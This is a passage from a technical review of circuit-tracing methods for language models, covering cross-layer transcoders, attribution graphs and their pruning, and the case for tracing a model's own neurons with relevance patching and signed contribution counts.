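The repetition may occur because the model has to keep amplifying information that later layers need. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, and each block divides its input by that norm. Anything written only once, at an early layer, therefore has a weaker effect on later blocks. On this view, the seven "Copenhagen" features mostly maintain the same information, and a graph that shows them as one feature loses little.

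Long chains also make a trace fragile. If the dictionary at one layer lacks a "Copenhagen" feature, the chain breaks there, and the researcher can't follow it back to the prompt. With a feature that writes directly to all later layers, the trace doesn't depend on each layer having its own copy.

Lindsey and colleagues add another argument, based on what they call cross-layer superposition. A model often has more layers than a computation needs. Two neighbouring MLP blocks can then work almost in parallel, each producing part of the same feature. A dictionary that covers only one of the blocks captures only the part that block produces.

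### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a single dictionary of features for many layers. It computes each feature's activation by adding up readings from every layer and setting negative totals to zero. It then uses that activation to help reconstruct the residual stream at every layer, with a separate decoder vector for each layer. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty that multiplies each feature's activation by the summed lengths of its decoder vectors.

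A crosscoder treats a feature as the same in two layers if it is active on the same pieces of text, even if its direction changes between them. Yun and co-workers had earlier fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a model, so each feature kept the same direction throughout. In Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder experiments, most features changed direction substantially across layers, though less than chance would predict.

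A crosscoder trained on the residual stream of an 18-layer model had a substantially lower loss than 18 separate sparse autoencoders with the same total number of features. This indicates that the layers hold a good deal of redundant structure. At large compute budgets, however, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the separate autoencoders to reach the same loss.

A basic crosscoder is unsuitable for tracing causes because a feature's activation depends partly on layers that come after the ones it helps to explain. Letting each feature read from one layer and write only to that layer and later ones fixes this. If the features also predict what the MLP blocks add to the residual stream, instead of the stream itself, the crosscoder becomes a cross-layer transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues reported only preliminary experiments with this version, and warned that the causal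 paths it showed would probably differ from those in the model.

### The cross-layer transcoder

A CLT has a set of features for each layer. Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream that enters the MLP block at layer ℓ. Ameisen and colleagues compute the activations of that layer's features as

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc(ℓ) is one feature's read vector. JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero, so weak readings don't activate the feature. The CLT then predicts the MLP output at layer ℓ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

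ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The matrix W_dec(k→ℓ) holds the vectors that features at layer k write at layer ℓ. Each feature therefore has one read vector and a separate write vector for its own layer and every later layer, and these write vectors can point in different directions.

For example, suppose a "Texas" feature at layer 10 writes (2, 0) at that layer and (−1, 1) at each of layers 11 and 12. (The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out attention and normalisation.) Because the residual stream adds up everything the blocks write, the feature's total contribution is (2, 0) after layer 10, (1, 1) after layer 11 and (0, 2) after layer 12. The direction representing Texas has turned 90 degrees, yet the graph still has one "Texas" node. A set of PLTs would need further features at layers 11 and 12 to write the same vectors.

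A CLT feature can write in a different direction at each layer, but it reads from a single layer along a single direction. If the model identifies a text as being about Texas at layer 10 on some prompts and at layer 14 on others, the CLT may need two features to represent this.

Training adjusts all the features at all layers together, to minimise the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the true MLP output, added up over layers. The sparsity loss for feature i, also summed over features and layers, is

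λ · tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

Here a_i is the feature's activation, and ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of the single vector formed by concatenating all its write vectors. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and c sets how quickly it rises. The function tanh grows almost in proportion to small inputs and levels off at 1 for large ones, so the penalty comes close to counting active features.

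This penalty favors a CLT that merges copies of a feature. One feature adds at most λ to the penalty however many layers it writes to, while ten active copies can add up to 10λ. The merging thus comes from training the CLT to give short descriptions, and it doesn't by itself show that the model handles the concept in one step.

A CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a set of PLTs with the same number of features, where L is the number of layers, because each feature needs a write vector for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that a CLT with 5 million features for Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 3,800 hours to train on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

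They also suggest that a design with fewer parameters might keep most of the benefit. It would learn one linear map between each pair of layers and apply it to all the features, instead of learning separate write vectors for every feature. This would work well if the directions for most concepts change in the same way between layers.

A replication by researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, tried an even simpler way to reduce the number of parameters. It gave each feature the same write vector at every layer, adjusting only the strength of its activation. This version did no better than another reduced-parameter design, which had performed about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters. The result is consistent with features needing to change direction between layers, but the shared-vector version also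 had fewer parameters than a full CLT, which may explain some of the shortfall.

### From an approximate copy of the model to an exact one

The most direct way to use a CLT is to replace every MLP output with the CLT's prediction and run the model. In this full replacement model, each layer's features read from a residual stream that earlier approximations have already altered, so errors build up and the features receive inputs unlike those in training.

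Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the full replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's. With the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, the two matched 50 percent of the time. They sampled prompts at random from an open collection of pretraining text, but kept only those where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80 percent confidence. This filter removes easy tokens, which would probably have raised the score. It also removes every case where the original model was wrong, so the figure does not estimate the match rate on ordinary text as a whole.

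A copy that disagrees half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. To trace one prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model, which agrees with the original exactly on that prompt. They first run the original model and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the numbers by which its normalisation steps divide. They then make three changes:

1. **Error terms.** At each layer and token position, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction, as a fixed vector.
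2. **Frozen attention patterns.** Each head moves information between positions with the weights it used in the original run, even if a feature's activation later changes.
3. **Frozen normalisation.** Each normalisation step divides by the recorded number, so it becomes multiplication by a constant.

After these changes, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own activation functions. The local replacement model amounts to one very large network whose units are the features active at each token position. Its output matches the original model's by construction, and would do so even if the CLT had no active features, because the error terms would then supply every MLP output in full. In a good local replacement model, the error terms account for little of the MLP outputs.

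Ameisen and colleagues compare this construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. Intervention experiments are needed to determine whether the two models still agree after a researcher changes a feature.

### What an edge measures

Let s be a source feature with activation a_s, and let t be a target feature at a later layer. The attribution from s to t is

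A(s→t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e_t

Here d_s(ℓ) is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the read vector of t. The sum runs over the layers where s writes before t reads. The Jacobian J(ℓ→t) is a matrix describing how a small change in the stream at the source's position after layer ℓ would alter the stream at the target's position when t reads it. It is computed with attention patterns, normalisation and MLP outputs held fixed.

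The Jacobian J sums the contributions of every route between the two points that avoids the MLP blocks. At each layer, a route can stay in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or pass through an attention head. A head multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix and by the attention weight between the two positions. If s and t are at the same position and no head contributes, J is the identity apart from normalisation, and the formula reduces to a read-write product for each layer.

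In the invented example, suppose the "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a "say Austin" feature at layer 13 has the read vector (0, 1). The three write vectors contribute 0, 1 and 1, so the edge is 3 × (0 + 1 + 1) = 6. A feature at layer 11 with the same read vector would receive 0, because the "Texas" feature has written only (2, 0) by then.

An edge is still invariant under rotation when it includes the Jacobian. A rotation Q turns d into Qd, e into Qe and J into QJQᵀ, and the Qs cancel in the product dᵀJe.

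Edges from token embeddings and error terms follow the same pattern, with the embedding or error term replacing the source's write vector. When the target is an output token, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector as the read vector. This removes the ambiguity in single-logit attributions, because adding the same vector to every unembedding leaves the difference unchanged.

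The frozen network is linear between features, so the stream that t reads is the sum of what earlier nodes wrote, each part carried forward by its own Jacobian. Taking the dot product of each part with e_t gives one number per source. These numbers, plus a constant if the dictionary has bias terms, add up to the target's pre-activation, which is its value before JumpReLU. For example, if "say Austin" receives 6 from "Texas", 2.5 from "say a capital", 1 from an error term and −1.5 from another feature, its pre-activation is 8.

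The activation itself can't be divided so exactly among its sources. If the threshold is 5 and the pre-activation is 8, of which "Texas" contributes 6, the activation is 8. Without "Texas", the pre-activation would be 2, which is below the threshold, so the activation would fall to zero. Removing a contribution of 6 would therefore lower the activation by 8. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating diffusion models, also supports explaining the pre-activation because it is still informative when the target feature is inactive. A researcher can use it to ask what kept a feature off, but must first guess which feature to examine, because a standard graph shows only active features.

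A program can compute all of a target's incoming edges at once, without listing the routes. It places the target's read vector at the point where the target reads and runs one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, through the frozen model. This gives a gradient at every earlier point, which the program multiplies by what each source wrote to get the edges. The amount of computation grows with the number of active features. With at most 7,500 features per graph, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports times from a few seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model to a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter model.

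Part of each edge, the product of read and write vectors along the residual stream alone, is the same on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried using this part to draw one wiring diagram for the whole model, but found many strong connections that made no sense. Millions of features share one stream, so almost every pair has some overlap. Even among the largest positive weights in the 18-layer model, a significant share joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. A graph for one prompt avoids most of this interference because an inactive source has an activation of zero and contributes nothing.

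### Pruning the graph

On the order of a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the nodes and edges that most affect the output, directly or indirectly.

They replace each attribution by its absolute value and divide by the total flowing into the same target, so that every target's incoming shares add up to 1. In the example above, the absolute values total 11, and "Texas" supplies 6/11, or about 55 percent, of the input to "say Austin". Call the matrix of these shares M. The entries of M² give the strength of all two-step paths, those of M³ all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

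B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

If "say Austin" supplies half the input to the output token "Austin", the path from "Texas" through "say Austin" has a strength of 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.27. A node's score is its total influence on the output tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

The algorithm ranks the nodes and keeps the top ones that together account for 80 percent of the influence. It then does the same for the remaining edges, with a threshold of 98 percent. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Because the algorithm takes absolute values, a feature that suppresses the answer ranks as high as one that promotes it equally strongly, but two large effects that cancel each other also rank high.

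Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary, and the choice of threshold greatly affects what a reader sees. For one prompt about an acronym, a node threshold of 95 percent left 236 nodes, the default of 80 percent left 55, and 70 percent left 27. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to a model that also takes images, instead drops every edge below a fixed size, wherever it is in the chain.

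Training and pruning both make graphs smaller, and the multi-organisation replication tested how best to combine them to reach a given size. It recommends training dictionaries with about five to ten times as many active features as the researcher wants in the end, then pruning the excess.

### How much of the computation the graphs capture

The first check on a CLT is how well it reconstructs the MLP outputs. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, with an average of 88 features active per token. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model, had about twice the error, 21.7 percent, even with 235 features active per token.

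Two further scores measure how much of a finished graph depends on error terms. The completeness score measures the share of each node's incoming edges that comes from features or tokens instead of error terms, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens, traced back along full paths. A path that starts at an error term but passes through features on its way to the output adds to the completeness score but not to the replacement score.

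Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for CLTs and PLTs with 10 million features each:

| Measure | Prompt | CLT | PLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | An analogy between capital cities | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | A sentence ending in "telephone" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | The same sentence | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Each row of the table compares two graphs for a single prompt, and "average path length" is an average over the paths within one graph. The researchers link to the graphs as illustrations and say they chose some of their linked examples for especially high or low scores. Their averages over a set of 260 prompts appear only as plotted curves. Those curves also favour CLTs, and the researchers describe the move from PLTs to CLTs as the largest improvement from any change of method. The evidence supports the direction of the difference, but the size of the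 gaps in the table may not be typical.

The scores are also less independent than they look. Suppose features account for 80 percent of the input at every step. A two-step path then traces 64 percent of the influence back to the prompt (0.8 × 0.8), and a four-step path only 41 percent. A CLT could therefore have a much higher replacement score than PLTs simply because its paths are shorter, even if its features account for no more of the input at each step. The nearly equal completeness scores in the table are consistent with this. Shorter paths are an advantage if the missing steps were only repetition, but less so if the CLT skipped steps the model actually performed.

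The comparison also gives both dictionaries the same number of features, which leaves the CLT with many more parameters. Ameisen and colleagues report that when they match training compute instead, CLTs do better on some measures and about equally well on others. The replication led by several organisations is a more independent test. Using GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers found that CLTs generally had better replacement scores for a given number of active features, even with equal numbers of parameters, though PLTs were not dramatically worse.

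One of their experiments shows why matching the model's output is not enough. They fine-tuned a set of PLTs on GPT-2 so that the full replacement model would predict the same next tokens as the original. A measure of disagreement between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The PLTs reproduced the output better without explaining more of how the model produced it.

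Averages can hide prompts where the method fails. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from. Graphs also explain little when the answer depends on which tokens the model attends to.

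CLTs also don't remove every kind of duplication. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specialised as the CLT grew. A larger CLT may merge a concept's copies across layers while splitting the concept by context within a layer. Researchers still group such features by hand before they describe a circuit, and none of the automatic methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried could replace this step.

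Their overall case is practical. With a CLT, attribution between features is exactly defined, the graphs are shorter, and less of the influence on the output comes from unexplained errors. They accept that the same procedure works with PLTs or even with the model's own neurons, and they expect better dictionaries to replace theirs.

### Open tools

Anthropic does not release the CLTs for its Claude models, so outside researchers needed their own software and dictionaries. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, developed the most widely used library, circuit-tracer, with mentorship from Ameisen and Lindsey. The library takes a single prompt, computes and prunes the graph, displays it for labelling, and lets the user change features to test the result (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, *circuit-tracer*, 2025). It handles models of up to 14 billion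 parameters, partly because it keeps the large decoder matrices on disk until it needs them. Earlier open work had stopped at 2 billion.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, runs the same library in a browser, and users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of the replication. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a separate library, Attribute. The company Goodfire wrote its own implementation and used it to study how GPT-2 compares numbers. Because these groups wrote their code separately, graphs of this kind are unlikely to result from an error in Anthropic's code.

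Training a CLT also takes less compute than it used to. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100 processors. It has 65,536 features at each of 16 layers. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These are higher than those in Anthropic's examples, but the models, prompts and numbers of active features all differ, so the scores don't show which dictionary is better.

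*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces back from a linear probe for a concept such as toxicity, instead of from an output token. A probe is a read vector, so it replaces the target's read vector in the formula. The graph can then show how a model came to represent a concept that the model never mentions. A 2026 update to Neuronpedia added graphs that also trace attention, using software from the OpenMOSS group.

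However, many of the open graphs don't use CLTs. The 2026 PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* lists CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, but only PLTs for the Qwen-3 models and Gemma 3, which goes up to 27 billion parameters. Graphs made with PLTs can still contain the chains of repeated features that CLTs were meant to remove, so their path lengths are not directly comparable with those in Anthropic's graphs.

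## The case for tracing the model's own neurons

A dictionary can shorten the graph, but it is a second network that has to be trained, and it leaves error terms in the graph. A graph built from the model's own neurons needs no error terms for the MLP blocks, because the neurons' contributions add up exactly to each block's output. The nonlinearity also determines which parts count as neurons, so the nodes don't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. Researchers can trace neurons at any point in training, whereas a dictionary fitted to one version of a model may not suit the next.

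The usual objection is that a circuit made of neurons would be too large and too muddled to read. Arora and colleagues tested whether it would be too large.

### Neuron activations and MLP outputs

Arora and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B on a subject-verb agreement benchmark with four sentence templates. In the simplest, the model should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". The others add a relative clause or a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which should be followed by "have". Each prompt has a partner in which the subject changes from singular to plural or the reverse. For each template, the researchers used 300 pairs to select a circuit and 40 others to test it.

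They scored every node by its attribution to the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and kept the highest-scoring ones. To test a circuit C, they ran the model with every node outside C fixed at its average activation over the dataset, a procedure called mean ablation. Let m(C) be the average logit difference in that run, m(M) the difference in the intact model, and m(∅) the difference with all the nodes fixed at their averages. Then

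faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's nodes fixed and the others left free. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, whereas a higher completeness score is better for attribution graphs. If the difference is 4 in the intact model, 0 in the fully ablated model, 3.6 with the circuit alone and 0.4 with the rest of the model alone, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

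Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits made of MLP output coordinates, even though both describe the same computation. In each layer, a fixed matrix converts 14,336 activations into 4,096 output coordinates. If a single neuron carried the whole difference between singular and plural, a circuit of activations would need one node. A circuit of output coordinates might need thousands, because the neuron's write vector probably has non-zero entries in nearly all 4,096 coordinates.

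Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons with SAEs used output coordinates as the neuron baseline, which made neurons look far more diffuse than they are. The team found the same factor of about 100 in Gemma 2 2B and a large gap in Gemma 2 9B.

This test is easier than it may sound because mean ablation preserves whatever all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. Attention heads also keep running, since only MLP neurons count as nodes. A faithfulness near 1 therefore means that the chosen neurons carry the singular-plural distinction, but not that they could produce the verb by themselves.

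### RelP, step by step

When Arora and colleagues scored nodes with integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to relevance patching (RelP) closed the rest of the gap. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) developed the method at about the same time in *RelP*. RelP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes an output score backwards through a network and divides it among the inputs at each step, keeping the total constant.

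RelP first runs the model normally. It then freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors, as in an attribution graph, along with part of each neuron's nonlinearity. In Llama's gated MLP, a neuron reads two values, g and u, from the residual stream, and its activation is g · σ(g) · u, where σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. RelP treats σ(g) as a constant, so the only nonlinearity left is the product of g and u.

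That product would cause double counting. Suppose g is 2 and u is 3. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives 2 × (0.88 × 3) = 5.28 for g and 3 × (0.88 × 2) = 5.28 for u. These add up to 10.56, twice the activation. Without a correction, attribution would double every time a path went through an MLP block. The half rule divides the gradient by two at each such product, so the two shares add up to 5.28.

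One backward pass through the frozen model gives a gradient for every neuron. RelP multiplies each gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two paired prompts, or by the activation itself if there is no partner prompt. The freezing affects only the scores, and Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

With RelP, a circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful and complete. It was as sparse as circuits built from SAEs trained on the MLP outputs. RelP needed one backward pass per prompt, compared with ten for integrated gradients. Neurons also did well when the researchers selected circuits from single prompts rather than pairs.

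Rezaei Jafari and colleagues provide separate evidence that RelP's scores are accurate. They compared the scores with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which the model has to name the person receiving an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP had a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. The gap was smaller in some other models and components, but a method as inaccurate as attribution patching was here could make any set of parts look diffuse.

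The connections between neurons are much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 percent. A person could look through 200 neurons but couldn't read a diagram with that many edges.

### Steering the Dallas circuit

The neuron version of the Dallas circuit, with its six hand-picked groups, came from 50 questions about state capitals. Arora and colleagues traced back from the sum of the five highest logits and kept each neuron that contributed at least 0.5 percent of the total. They also removed 12 neurons by hand because these were active in every dataset and at many token positions.

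To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's new answer. Five of the six groups changed the top answer as expected from their labels. Changing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. The sixth group, for the concept of a state, did not change the top answer. The researchers chose the constant separately for each group, so the experiment shows that the groups can have these effects, but not that their attributions predict the size of the effects.

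According to its automatic description, one neuron in layer 23 responds to "is" in statements about state capitals. In a test on the whole dataset, rescaling this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. The neuron had a consistent role across prompts, and finding it required no dictionary.

### Counting contributions with their signs

The number of neurons a prediction seems to need also depends on how we add up their contributions. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) studied a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 design and measured each component's direct contribution to the predicted token's logit. The model has 46,080 components, counting both MLP neurons and the separate channels of attention heads. Some contributions are positive and some negative, and their sum is the net.

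Suppose one component contributes 6 and another 4, while 1,000 components contribute 0.1 each and another 1,000 contribute −0.1 each. The net is 10, and the two large components are enough to reach 90 percent of it. But the absolute values add up to 210, and it takes 1,792 components to reach 90 percent of that. Oskin found the same effect on a larger scale. On the same predictions, it took 53 components to reach 90 percent of the net and 23,971 to reach 90 percent of the absolute total.

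Oskin then asked which components were necessary for the prediction, and which could produce it alone. The table shows medians for the main model and the range of medians across twelve models from other developers, which have 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

| Number of components | Main model | Twelve other models |
|---|---|---|
| To reach 90 percent of the absolute total | 23,971 | 3,291 to 210,394 |
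| To reach 90 percent of the net | 53 | 31 to 330 |
| To change the predicted token when removed | 13 | 6 to 34 |
| To reproduce the token when kept alone | 8 | 2 to 16 |

The figure of 53 comes from arithmetic alone, with nothing removed from the model. To get 13, Oskin removed more and more of the largest contributors at the position of the prediction until the predicted token changed. Removing the same number at random rarely changed it.

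Oskin got the figure of 8 by searching for a small set of components that could reproduce the token on its own. The search set the output of every other component at that position to zero, and the remaining components recomputed their activations from what was left. Eight random components did not reproduce the token on any of 115 predictions, and the eight largest contributors did so on only 7 percent. The successful sets therefore include both the large contributors and the components that feed them.

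These very small sets come from stripping down only one token position. The model still processes all earlier positions normally, so an attention channel in a set can bring in the results of much other computation. The medians also leave out the predictions on which the search failed. In Llama 3.2 1B, the search succeeded on only 60 of 150 predictions, and those may be the ones with the simplest circuits.

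### What dividing by the net leaves unexplained

In Oskin's main model, the contributions against the predicted token added up to about 20 times the net, so those in favour must have totalled about 21 times. The 53 components supply 0.9 times the net, which is only about 4 percent of the positive total. Dividing their contribution by the net assumes that the negative contributions cancel the other 96 percent. The totals would be the same if the negative contributions cancelled those of the 53 components instead and left some of the smaller positive ones uncancelled.

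The removal experiments justify singling out the large contributors, but they also show that the sum is an imperfect guide to cause and effect. When Oskin removed the top contributors, the token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the amount their contributions predicted, because the remaining components changed their behaviour and partly compensated.

The accounting also credits only what a component writes directly to the output, so a "Texas" neuron that acts entirely through a "say Austin" neuron gets no credit. When Oskin traced each component's inputs back through the model, the lists grew from a few dozen components to between 700 and 11,114 across the twelve models, which is still only 1 to 3 percent of each model.

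Oskin argues that the cancelling contributions mostly move information between layers and keep the stream organised. In support, a fixed linear map of the stream entering a layer accounts for 74 percent of the layer's update, measured by length. But a linear map can also do useful computation, such as turning one concept's direction into another's, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

We also can't simply replace absolute values with signed ones when pruning an attribution graph. Oskin cites work by Chen and co-workers, who divided by signed totals layer after layer. The effects of small denominators compounded, and their ranking of components became no better than chance. Ameisen and colleagues use absolute values, which avoids this problem but keeps contributions that cancel each other out.

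A low count is not always a good sign, either. In one of Oskin's failed training runs, a single component accounted for 90 percent of the net. The model was much worse at predicting text, so its predictions were easier to explain.

### Why Anthropic's comparison favoured dictionaries

Ameisen and colleagues had judged neurons much less favourably in 2025. They compared CLTs and PLTs with neurons on reconstruction error, the number of active units and automated interpretability scores, and both kinds of dictionary did substantially better. To make the neurons sparse, the researchers set every activation below a threshold to zero, trying a range of thresholds.

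A threshold on activation is a poor way to find the neurons that matter for a particular answer. A neuron with an activation of 0.5 may matter a great deal if its write vector favours "are" over "is", while one with an activation of 5 may affect both verbs equally. RelP ranks neurons by their effect on the answer. The two studies also treated discarded neurons differently. Zeroing thousands of weakly active neurons removes their combined contribution, whereas mean ablation keeps the average of that contribution. Arora and colleagues object that Anthropic's researchers never reported the most direct comparison, running their own tracing algorithm on neurons without a threshold.

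The tasks differed just as much. Ameisen and colleagues tried to reconstruct every MLP output well on varied text, while Arora and colleagues tried to preserve the difference between two verb forms in four templates. A few hundred neurons could easily preserve that one grammatical distinction and still reconstruct the full output badly.

The dictionaries also differed, because Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs, not transcoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both kinds of dictionary on a transformer built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. The SAE had 3.8 times as much error as the transcoder, and the transcoder's write vectors matched the known vectors much more closely. Matching an SAE is therefore easier than matching a transcoder.

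In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most strongly active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B, zeroed the rest, and compared the result directly with transcoders. Like Ameisen and colleagues, they found that the remaining neurons did worse than transcoders both at reconstructing the MLP outputs and at preserving the model's predictions. They then trained a linear map for each layer to adjust the output of these neurons. With this correction, the neurons preserved the predictions better than transcoders did, but still reconstructed the MLP outputs less well.

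So which method does better can depend on the measure, even within one model. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. But the comparison favours neurons, because the linear maps were trained partly to match the model's predictions and the transcoders were not given that extra training. Such tuning had improved how well PLTs matched GPT-2's predictions. Adding a trained correction also gives up some of the simplicity that made neurons attractive, though RelP itself doesn't need one.

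### Transcoder features that are neurons

Neurons and transcoder features also overlap more than the dispute suggests. Shabalin and Piotrowski use the term "neuron features" for transcoder features whose read and write vectors both closely match those of a single neuron. Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up between 6 and 37 percent of the dictionary, depending on the model and its size, but 58 to 83 percent of all feature activations. In the last third of the layers, they made up about 40 percent or more of the nodes in attribution graphs for nearly every transcoder tested. A graph built from transcoders may therefore contain many of the same parts as a graph built from neurons, which could help explain why the two versions of the Dallas circuit look so similar.

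Neuron features also account for most of the resemblance between the transcoder's computation and the MLP block's. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how similarly the two respond to small changes in the input, using a cosine similarity between their Jacobians. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder had a low score of about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. This is evidence that the other features do little to reproduce the block's response to small changes, though the comparison doesn't test larger interventions.

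### Where neurons still fall short

The strongest remaining argument against neurons is that many have several meanings. In one agreement circuit, Arora and colleagues found a neuron that activates positively on the English "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Treating positive and negative activations as two separate units helps with cases like this. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran an automated test of how easy it is to tell one unit's examples from another's. Neurons split this way did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples covered the full range of activations. A label based on a neuron's strongest examples may therefore be wrong on a prompt where the neuron is only weakly active.

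Transcoders can sometimes separate the meanings. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons at layer 22 were active, and each also responded to unrelated things. The transcoder combined small groups of neurons into features that responded specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski see this as preliminary evidence that dictionaries can resolve real ambiguity, but they are unsure how much the model itself uses such features.

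Neurons are also bad at isolating rare, specific patterns. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 76 percent of the time, and the best-matching neuron almost never was. Neurons did better, at 20 percent, in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model that has many more neurons but uses only some of them for each token. Neuron graphs also had lower replacement scores than graphs from the Gemma Scope transcoders at practical sizes, though not lower than graphs from another common type of transcoder.

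Subject-verb agreement hardly tests these weaknesses. Grammatical number matters in almost every English sentence, so training is likely to produce neurons dedicated to it. A prediction that depends on an unusual name or a set phrase might come from a combination of many neurons, none of which means much by itself. A neuron circuit for such a prediction could be faithful and small but still hard to understand.

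## The case for reading each layer in its own coordinates

A circuit is readable only if its neurons or features have labels. A quick way to label a neuron is to multiply its write vector by the unembedding matrix and list the tokens whose scores rise most. This works well near the end of the model, where a neuron's output goes almost directly to the prediction. An early neuron mostly affects later blocks, which may use its write vector for something the token list doesn't suggest.

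One response is to treat a direction as meaningful only relative to its layer. The same direction can mean different things at different layers, even though the skip connection gives every layer the same axes, just as the word "gift" means a present in English and poison in German. Training pushes the blocks that read a concept to match the blocks that wrote it, but it doesn't require every layer to use the same direction for that concept. On this view, comparing directions at two layers requires a transport map, a matrix that carries a direction at one layer to its counterpart at the other.

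### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. For a stream vector h at an intermediate layer, it computes

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's final normalisation step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining blocks added nothing. We can read it as a list of the concepts present at that layer only if we assume that each concept already points in its final direction.

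*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article with a small reproduction, applies the logit lens to Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers give ordinary continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. Either the model identifies the spider late, or it does so earlier in a form that the final unembedding can't decode.

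In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tried to correct for changing coordinates with the tuned lens. For each layer, they trained an affine map, which multiplies h by a matrix and adds a fixed vector called a bias, to match the model's final prediction. Separate maps allow for a different coordinate system at every layer, but the training objective also rewards each map for using any information in h that helps it match that prediction.

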